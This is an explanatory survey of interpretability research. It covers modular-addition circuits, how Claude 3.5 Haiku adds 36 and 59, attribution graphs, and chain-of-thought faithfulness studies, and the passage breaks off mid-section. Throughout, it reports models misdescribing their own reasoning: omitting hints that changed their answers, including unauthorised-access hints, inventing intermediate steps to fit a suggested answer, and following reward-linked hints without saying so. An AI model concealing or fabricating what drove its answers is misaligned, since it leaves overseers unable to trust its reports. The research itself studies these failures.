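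Tests on new questions show that the network learned a general method and didn't just store answers, but only long after the method starts to form. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on this method at each stage of training by removing the method's contribution from its output. Between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, the removal harmed its answers to the training questions more and more, while its test scores barely moved. The test scores jumped only later, when weight decay, a pressure in training towards smaller parameters, cleared away the memorised answers. An examiner who tested the network at pass 9,000 would have seen only memorisation, although most of the general method was already in place.

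### Adding by turning around a circle

The method that Nanda and colleagues recovered has three steps.

1. The network places each number on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the angle $wa$, which the network stores as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

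$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. For every possible answer $c$, the network turns back by the angle $wc$ and takes the cosine, which gives $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and smaller otherwise.

The network does this on several circles at once, each with its own $w$, and adds up the results. Leaving out the weight that each circle gets, the score for answer $c$ is

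$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{w} \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30°, so to add 9 + 5, the 9 lies at 270° and the 5 at 150°. The identities give the cosine of the total angle as 0.5 and the sine as 0.87, which correspond to 60°, the position of 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

So 2 has the highest score, but only by 0.13. A second circle, on which each hour is 150° instead of 30°, widens the gap. On that circle, 2 again scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. The total for 2 across both circles is 2, and no wrong answer totals more than 1. The trained network used five circles. Extra circles help it more than they help a clock, because with 113 positions and a single circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998.

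Nanda and colleagues found that the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five waves from the scores made the network do much worse, and removing everything except the five waves made it do slightly better. Few claims about the inside of a network have such complete support, and this one took a lot of manual work on a network with only one layer and one task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines why ordinary training, starting from random numbers, settles on waves like these.

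### Two methods with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two slightly different networks on addition modulo 59. Both learned to answer every question correctly. The network with ordinary attention turned around the circle as described above, which they call the clock algorithm. This requires multiplying numbers that depend on the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The researchers held attention constant in the other network, which learned what they call the pizza algorithm.

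The pizza algorithm averages the two numbers' points on the circle to get a midpoint inside it. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 210°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one straight line through the centre, running from 30° to 210°. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is on the 210° side, and that of 11 and 3 is on the 30° side. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line is closest to the midpoint. The areas closest to each line are slices of the circle.

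This has a weakness. The numbers 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but they are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The score for an answer shows the same weakness:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is 1 for 7 + 7, 0.5 for 9 + 5 and 0 for 10 + 4. A pizza network handles pairs like 10 and 4 by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

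Zhong and colleagues told the networks apart by looking at this factor. In the pizza network, the score of the right answer depended heavily on the distance between the two inputs. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. With one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely at certain distances between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. The scores behind the answers are therefore a strong clue to which method a network uses, but the answers alone give no clue. Other methods are possible too, since only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles at all.

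The clock and the pizza may not be different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, the neurons for each circle respond to a group of candidate answers, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every group. The two papers can both be correct, because Zhong and colleagues describe how the network transforms the numbers, while McCracken and colleagues describe what the transformations achieve. Which algorithm the network uses therefore depends on how detailed a description the person asking wants.

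### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A production language model has many layers and has learned thousands of other things besides addition. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They made an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on the way to one output. According to the graph, the model works on two parts of the problem in parallel:

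- **Size.** Features for numbers of about the right size feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This in turn activates a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a feature for that pair of endings. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The numbers ending in 5 near 92 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. The estimate can be rough, since anything between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer. This simplifies the real graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, also describes a path of intermediate precision.

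Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs a feature for the pair of endings instead of detecting the sum directly. A feature becomes active when its inputs add up to more than a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect sums of 5, with the first digit $x$ contributing $g(x)$ and the second digit $y$ contributing $h(y)$. Whatever these contributions are,

$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)].$$

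If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed the threshold, then at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must exceed it too, and neither of those adds up to 5. The model therefore has to recognise particular pairs first and group those with the same sum in a later step.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts with no plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model has to predict the year of publication, which is 1995 (36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model applies addition without being told to, while the language models in the orbit experiment failed to do the same with the law of gravity.

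### The model's account of the same sum

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum in a conversation, and asked how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. The researchers made another graph for the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not changed its method.

The reply is only partly right as a description of the process, though it would be a good explanation for a child. The model has a feature that matches numbers ending in 6 and 9 with a sum ending in 5, which resembles the step 6 + 9 = 15. But the researchers found no carrying and no addition of the tens digits, only the estimate of the whole sum.

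They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. To predict the next entry in a table of costs, a model has to get the number right, and training changes its parameters in whatever way makes the right number more likely. The table contains no method to copy. To predict the next sentence of a textbook passage on addition, a model has to write what people write, such as a description of carrying the one. Neither task rewards an explanation for matching the circuit that does the adding. Human raters don't reward this either, because they see only the text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the same explanation.

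This explanation is plausible, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test it by changing what a model reads in training. If they are right, a model whose training texts all explained addition by rounding (59 is nearly 60, so 36 + 59 is 96 minus 1) should describe rounding, however it actually adds. The example is one reply about one sum, so it cannot show how often models misdescribe their arithmetic. The paper includes related cases, such as one in which the model reasoned backwards from a hint.

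### Building and testing an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs from features instead of single neurons, in four steps.

1. **Replace the MLP layers.** They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reproduced output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

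$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

   where the $W$s are learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises errors and also penalises having many features active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

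2. **Adjust the replacement to one prompt.** The researchers copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP output, they add the missing amount as an error term. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

3. **Calculate the links.** With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activation of $s$ times the weight between them.

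4. **Prune and label.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers keep the features and links that affect the output most, which removes about nine tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Then they group similar features by hand and name the groups.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change features in the original and check whether the effects match the graph.

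Lindsey and colleagues' clearest example is the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could recall a memorised connection between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that the state is Texas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

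Then they replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence and noted which features represented California. They returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain this result, because Dallas was still in the sentence. But the graph also contained direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

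The tests on 36 + 59 gave less clear results. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the ending 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the ending 9 should likewise have given 92, but it gave 91, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The 98 isn't evidence against the schoolbook method, since 9 + 9 also carries a one. Better evidence against it is that suppressing the last-digit features left the size estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the size features did not change the last digit. In the schoolbook method the tens depend on the carried one, so the two would be less independent.

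### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they are not a representative sample of the model's behaviour. The graphs for these cases still cover only part of the computation. Anthropic says that understanding one graph takes a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words.

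The features also reproduce the model imperfectly. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. When the researchers ran the replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model without error terms, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easy ones. In an attribution graph, error terms make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them, so they could hide a carrying step. The graph and the interventions are therefore good evidence that the model estimates the sum's size and finds its last digit separately, but weaker evidence that it does no carrying at all.

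Fixing the attention patterns also hides other parts of the process. When the model is asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the graph traces its answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model picked 1945. A later version of the method adds attention to the graphs.

The replacement model could also reach the same output as the original through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making identical changes in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the similarity fell over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable about short chains of influence than about long ones.

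Finally, people have to name the features. Addition is the easiest case, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when a feature is active. Before they did this, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it detects a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. Researchers can't test every case for a feature related to something like refusing a request, and some interpretability methods find tidy features even in untrained networks.

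### People also misdescribe their arithmetic

One could reply that people are no better at explaining how they add. Anthropic itself points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. Someone who sees at once that 36 + 59 is 95 may well say they carried the one when asked how they got it, because that is how they learned to explain addition.

The model's wrong account of how it adds doesn't show that it cannot really add. People who give wrong accounts of their mental arithmetic can still add, and the model's feature for adding 6 and 9 works in price tables and journal citations. But the comparison with people doesn't make the model's account more accurate, and if people's accounts are unreliable too, we should trust both less.

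The comparison with people is also less exact than it seems. The model's account fails because it includes a step, carrying the one, for which the researchers found no counterpart. It would be unfair to fault the model for leaving out its features, since nobody expects people to report what their neurons did. A person would make the same mistake as the model if they rounded 59 to 60, subtracted 1 at the end, and then said they carried. Some people surely do this, but the experiment had no human participants, so we cannot say whether the model does it more often than they do. People can also follow the schoolbook method on paper, writing the carried one above the tens column, and then their account is accurate.

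### Addition in open models

Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not published its parameters, but they can study open models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had already described arithmetic in such models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as results in a certain range, and together favour the right answer.

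Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix. To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then restored the original number's activation at one layer, which raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. Inserting only the matching point on the helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. For multiplication and division, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the activations, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

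Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm, mainly because the sum itself appears as a helix that affects the answer. But the pizza algorithm also ends with the sum on a circle, so this is stronger evidence of how the models represent the sum than of how they calculate it. The representation fits what the Anthropic researchers found, since a circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit and a circle that repeats every 100 gives the rough size. Ameisen and colleagues note the similarity but also found features that waves don't describe well, such as one for sums that start with 9.

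In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, which suggested that the model would instead turn halfway around it, as on a clock. A probe found this circle at the word "August", but not at the point where the model did the adding. The same 28 neurons in one layer help with months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

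The researchers confirmed this by copying activations from one prompt into another. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, sometimes 114, and never became more likely to name a month. Moving 6 + 8 into a question about months usually produced "February". They could also change the answer by adjusting the number circles directly, but only at ten times the circles' normal size. For this reason, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the research company Goodfire's own summary of the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

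The model often gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues transplanted its activations from such questions into addition problems, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. It had correctly added 10 and 20 but failed to turn 30 into June.

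## Written reasoning that omits what changed the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59 only after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Many current models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it several lines later. The chain of thought can therefore be part of the process that produces the answer, and it might describe that process better than an explanation added afterwards.

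Many researchers assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had a language model classify 1,000 papers that use written reasoning. In 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or a safety claim depended on this assumption.

### The hint experiment

Researchers usually test this assumption by changing something in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and instead justified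 whichever option they had picked.

Later versions add a hint to the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed and the new answer is the hinted one.
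4. Check whether the reasoning in the second run acknowledges the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the hint, with the hint acknowledged}}{\text{all answers that moved to the hint}}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice, once without a hint and once with one. With the hint, it keeps its answer on 780, switches to the hinted option on 200 and switches to another option on 20. Only the 200 count toward the disclosure rate, which is 25% if the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of them. In the other 150, a reader would see an argument for a wrong answer but no sign of why the model chose it.

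The experiment uses only inputs and outputs, so it is still a way of judging from outside, but it gives evidence that no single response contains. It also has a loophole, because a model that mentioned every hint, including those it ignored, would score 100%.

### Anthropic's results from 2025

In 2025, Anthropic ran the experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Some hints were innocent, such as a professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were more worrying, as when the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer and left it to decide whether to use it.

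Averaged across hint types, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

Reasoning that omitted the hint was substantially longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't seem to explain the omission. It may take more words to argue for a wrong option than to say that a professor recommended it. The models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

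Anthropic then tested whether a model that relied more on its written reasoning would disclose more. The researchers trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding it for correct results. The disclosure rate rose at first, with a relative increase of 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but it levelled off at 28% on the first set and 20% on the second.

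In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to do this on more than 99% of the prompts, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the answer, so mentioning the hint earned no extra reward. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar result for arithmetic, using hints that were right 75% of the time. After ordinary training, the model followed hints even when they were wrong, and it rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training each made it mention hints substantially more often.

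Anthropic acknowledges that hints like these are contrived. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without any written reasoning, which seems the more important limitation. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, it may have to show what it relies on.

### Hint experiments on newer models

Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs, or 29%. The average disclosure rate was 69.7%, far above Anthropic's figures, and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not clearly disclose hints more often.

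DeepSeek R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the gap between the studies doesn't show that models became much more open in a year. Comparisons within Young's study are safer. There, the newer DeepSeek model had a higher rate than R1, and Qwen3.5-27B (68.3%) had a higher rate than the older QwQ-32B (56.3%). This is some evidence of improvement, but it comes from only two pairs of models.

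The definition of acknowledgement matters a lot. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale phrases, such as "professor said", counted any match as acknowledgement, and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Type of hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
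| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata with an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For an expert's opinion, the rate is either about half or nearly all, depending on what counts as disclosure. The reasoning may mention that a professor favours B, include a plan to solve the problem independently, and then arrive at B. The word search counts this as disclosure, but a stricter judge may not. The mention does at least alert the reader that the professor's opinion may have influenced the answer.

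A reader who sees only the final answer gets much less warning. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers could also omit it because they leave out most of the reasoning.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, on a task closer to ordinary use. They asked the models about matters of opinion, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them clues to the user's views. Some clues were plain summaries ("explicit"), and others were raw emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer the view ("implicit"). The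 clue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's files. The reasoning passed only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the clue came from a tool than from a message, and less often when it was implicit. Instructing the models to say how each source had shaped the answer did not reliably help. It narrowed the difference between tools and messages for seven models, but for four of those, mainly because they became less open about clues in messages.

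One weakness is that each issue had two sides, so an answer that takes a side will match the user's view about half the time by chance. Overall, between 43% and 58% of the answers matched. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the same model had stayed neutral without the clue, but this doesn't show that the clue determined which side the model took. Some of the undisclosed tailoring may be coincidence. If clues from tools have less influence, coincidence could also explain part of the difference between tools and messages.

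Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, try to detect tailored answers. It did only slightly better when it could read the reasoning as well as the answer, and when the clues came from tools, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The hint experiment can show that a hint changed the answer, but not how. The model might copy the hint at the end regardless of its reasoning, or the hint might shape the reasoning steps. Lindsey and colleagues investigated this using attribution graphs, which trace how some features influenced others, in the same study that mapped how the model computes 36 + 59.

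Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and suggested, wrongly, that the answer was 4. The model can't easily calculate such a cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that the result was therefore 4. According to a graph of the model's internal computation, it had obtained the 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5.

Anthropic compares this with two other cases. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, so the model had done the step it described. When given a difficult cosine and no hint, the model claimed to have calculated it, but they found no trace of the calculation. A reader with a calculator could tell that the cosine was wrong, but not whether the model had guessed it or worked it out from the hint.

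The graph can show where a particular step came from, which the hint experiment cannot do. But the graph covers only part of the computation, and there are only a few chosen examples from one model, while the hint experiment covers thousands of cases. The two methods support each other here because the graph shows one way an unmentioned hint can produce a detailed argument.

Probes on a model's activations fall between judging its explanation from outside and knowing the process that produced it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on three small open models. They kept only responses that gave the hinted answer and, according to a keyword check, didn't mention the hint. The probe had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. It did this better from the activations at the end of the reasoning than GPT-5-nano,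 a small OpenAI model, did from the text. In a related test, a probe applied before the model had written anything predicted whether the hint would change the answer about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all the reasoning.

Once trained, the probe needs only one run, which is practical because ordinary users rarely ask the same question with and without a hint. But it gives weaker evidence about the process than an intervention would. Models probably change their answers mostly on questions they are unsure about, so the probe might partly be detecting uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin also found that a probe could often recover which option the hint had named even when the model had not followed it, so the presence of the hint in the activations doesn't establish that the model used it.

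The early predictions fit other evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on activations from just before the reasoning began and concluded that models often settle on an answer by then.

### Does leaving out the hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint experiment doesn't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. No text could include everything that happens in a large network, so a missing hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false.

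First, they sampled many responses to each hinted question, reasoning that if a model were systematically hiding the hint, more samples would not reveal it. For the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for two Llama models. For hints in metadata or in marks beside the answers, extra samples made little difference.

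The 90% is less impressive than it looks. If each response has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81.$$

A model that omits the hint nine times out of ten would still score 81%. That score is good evidence that the model can mention the hint, but a user normally gets only one response.

Zaman and Srivastava's second kind of evidence is that the reasoning often affects the answer even when it omits the hint. In many of their tests, replacing such reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and the highest figure was 60%. They also found that part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the reasoning. But reasoning can affect an answer without describing where the answer came from. The cosine of 0.8 may well have helped the model write 4 on the next line, even though the model invented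 it to fit the hint.

Barez and colleagues agree that faithful reasoning can leave out most of the internal computation, but they require it to include the causes that mattered most. The hint experiment counts only cases where adding the hint changed the answer, so the hint seems to be the kind of cause the reasoning should include. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the other steps may still be accurate, and a disclosure rate of 25% does not mean that 75% of the reasoning is false.

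### Explanations that help predict what a model will do

Researchers can measure how much people learn about a model from its explanation, instead of looking for one missing cause. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose a model outputs a diagnosis of heart disease and an explanation that the patient's age was decisive. An observer should then expect a different answer about a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

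They had a second model play the observer. It saw a question, the first model's answer and a similar question, and predicted what the first model would answer. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers then compared its accuracy $A$ in the two conditions, using a measure they call normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

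If the observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The same 6-point gain from a starting accuracy of 60% would give only 15%, because there was more room to improve. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative score means that the explanations made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. By subject, scores ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. The questions were realistic cases from existing datasets with no planted hints, so the finding is closer to ordinary use than most of the evidence against written reasoning.

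Explanations misled every observer in 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive straight on. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures and did not mention sex. When the researchers swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it swerved into the men.

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour without describing the process behind it, as Claude's addition shows. Someone who believed that Claude carried the one would correctly predict its answer to 36 + 59 and to every other sum it gets right, but would be wrong about how Claude found those answers. A good score therefore shows that an explanation contains information about what the model tends to decide, but doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful in the sense of matching the process.

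Mayne and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Any sensible explanation of an answer might help an observer, whoever wrote it, so they replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 family, where the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the replacements 31.7%. It was smallest for Google's Gemma 3, where the scores were 35.0% and 33.2%.

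So a model with no access to the process could provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues take the rest as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Models that write reasoning before answering could get this advantage from that text, but the Gemma 3 models don't write reasoning first and still had an advantage.

The experiment does not exclude another explanation. A model that tends to associate heart disease with age may both give age a lot of weight and write about age when it explains itself. Its explanation would then predict its answers better than an outsider's would, because the same tendency produced both. To show that the model was reporting on its own process, researchers would have to change that process in a particular case and check that the explanation changed with it.

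### Training models to mention what influenced them

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to train models directly to explain their answers faithfully. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model asked why Jordan did this might answer "to be helpful". If the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model might switch to "to take credit", and a faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy.

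Training compared the model's answers with and without an inserted word or phrase. The model received a reward of 1 if the insertion changed the answer and the explanation mentioned it, or if the insertion didn't change the answer and the explanation left it out. Otherwise it received no reward. This closes the loophole in the hint experiment, because a model that mentions everything gets no reward when the insertion has no effect.

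They scored the result by the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose 50 insertions change the answer and the model mentions 40 of them, while another 50 have no effect and it mentions 10 of those. The correlation is

$$\frac{40 \times 40 - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 50 \times 50}} = 0.6.$$

A model that mentioned all 100, or none, would show no correlation. For the two models in the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the correlation started near zero and reached up to 0.664 after training, and up to 0.691 on types of question they had not trained on. If the two kinds of insertion were equally common and errors were spread evenly between them, a correlation of 0.664 would mean the model chose correctly in about 83% of cases.

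Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at this, with correlations above 0.66, but their explanations still omitted the same influences. So an omission doesn't always mean the model lacks the information. Rewarding explanations seems to have taught models to mention influences they could already detect.

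The ability did not transfer well. Training on random words helped Llama a little with inserted phrases giving the user's opinion, but it did not help Qwen, and training on opinions did not help either model with random words. The models may have learned which kinds of insertion tend to affect their answers rather than a general ability to report causes. The reward also used no measurements from inside the model. Cheah and colleagues say explicitly that observed influence is a proxy for the internal process, and a model could learn to name the right cause while giving a false account of how it led to the answer.

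### Do these tests suit language models?

Almost all of these experiments change an input and attribute the new answer to the change. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such tests suit language models badly. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and even removing a comma can change its answer. Some tests rely on the answer changing when researchers delete the words listed as important in an explanation, but a model may give the same answer from memory. Changing the input can also make the text unnatural and cause behaviour that would not otherwise occur.

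The first two problems affect the hint experiment, but researchers can measure them. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 questions, adding an irrelevant sentence changes 90 answers, spread evenly over the three other options. About 30 of the 200 answers that moved to the hint would have moved there anyway, so in those cases the model had no influence to disclose. If all 50 acknowledgements came from the other 170, the disclosure rate would be 29% instead of 25%. The correction is worth making, but it is too small to explain the low rates in Anthropic's study unless those models' answers were far more erratic than in this example.

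Herrewijnen and colleagues also claim that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. This seems too strong. A model writing an explanation can use activations from earlier positions in the text, and the models that Cheah and colleagues trained could often report correctly whether a word had changed their answer. Such access may be partial and unreliable, but the experiments give no reason to rule it out.

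Herrewijnen and colleagues advise treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to assess. A doctor could ask a model for the evidence for and against several diagnoses, check it against the patient's records and then decide, without assuming that the model had used the evidence in the same way. But someone deciding whether to trust the model's own verdict needs to know what it relied on, and checking the records doesn't reveal that. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

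## When a model says it is confused

So far the explanations have been about answers, such as how a model added two numbers or why it chose option B. Models also describe their own condition. Suppose a user disputes a model's verdict on the amplitudes 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, and the model replies, "I'm confused." This is harder to check than a claim to have carried the one, because it isn't clear what would make it true. The word could refer to at least four things:

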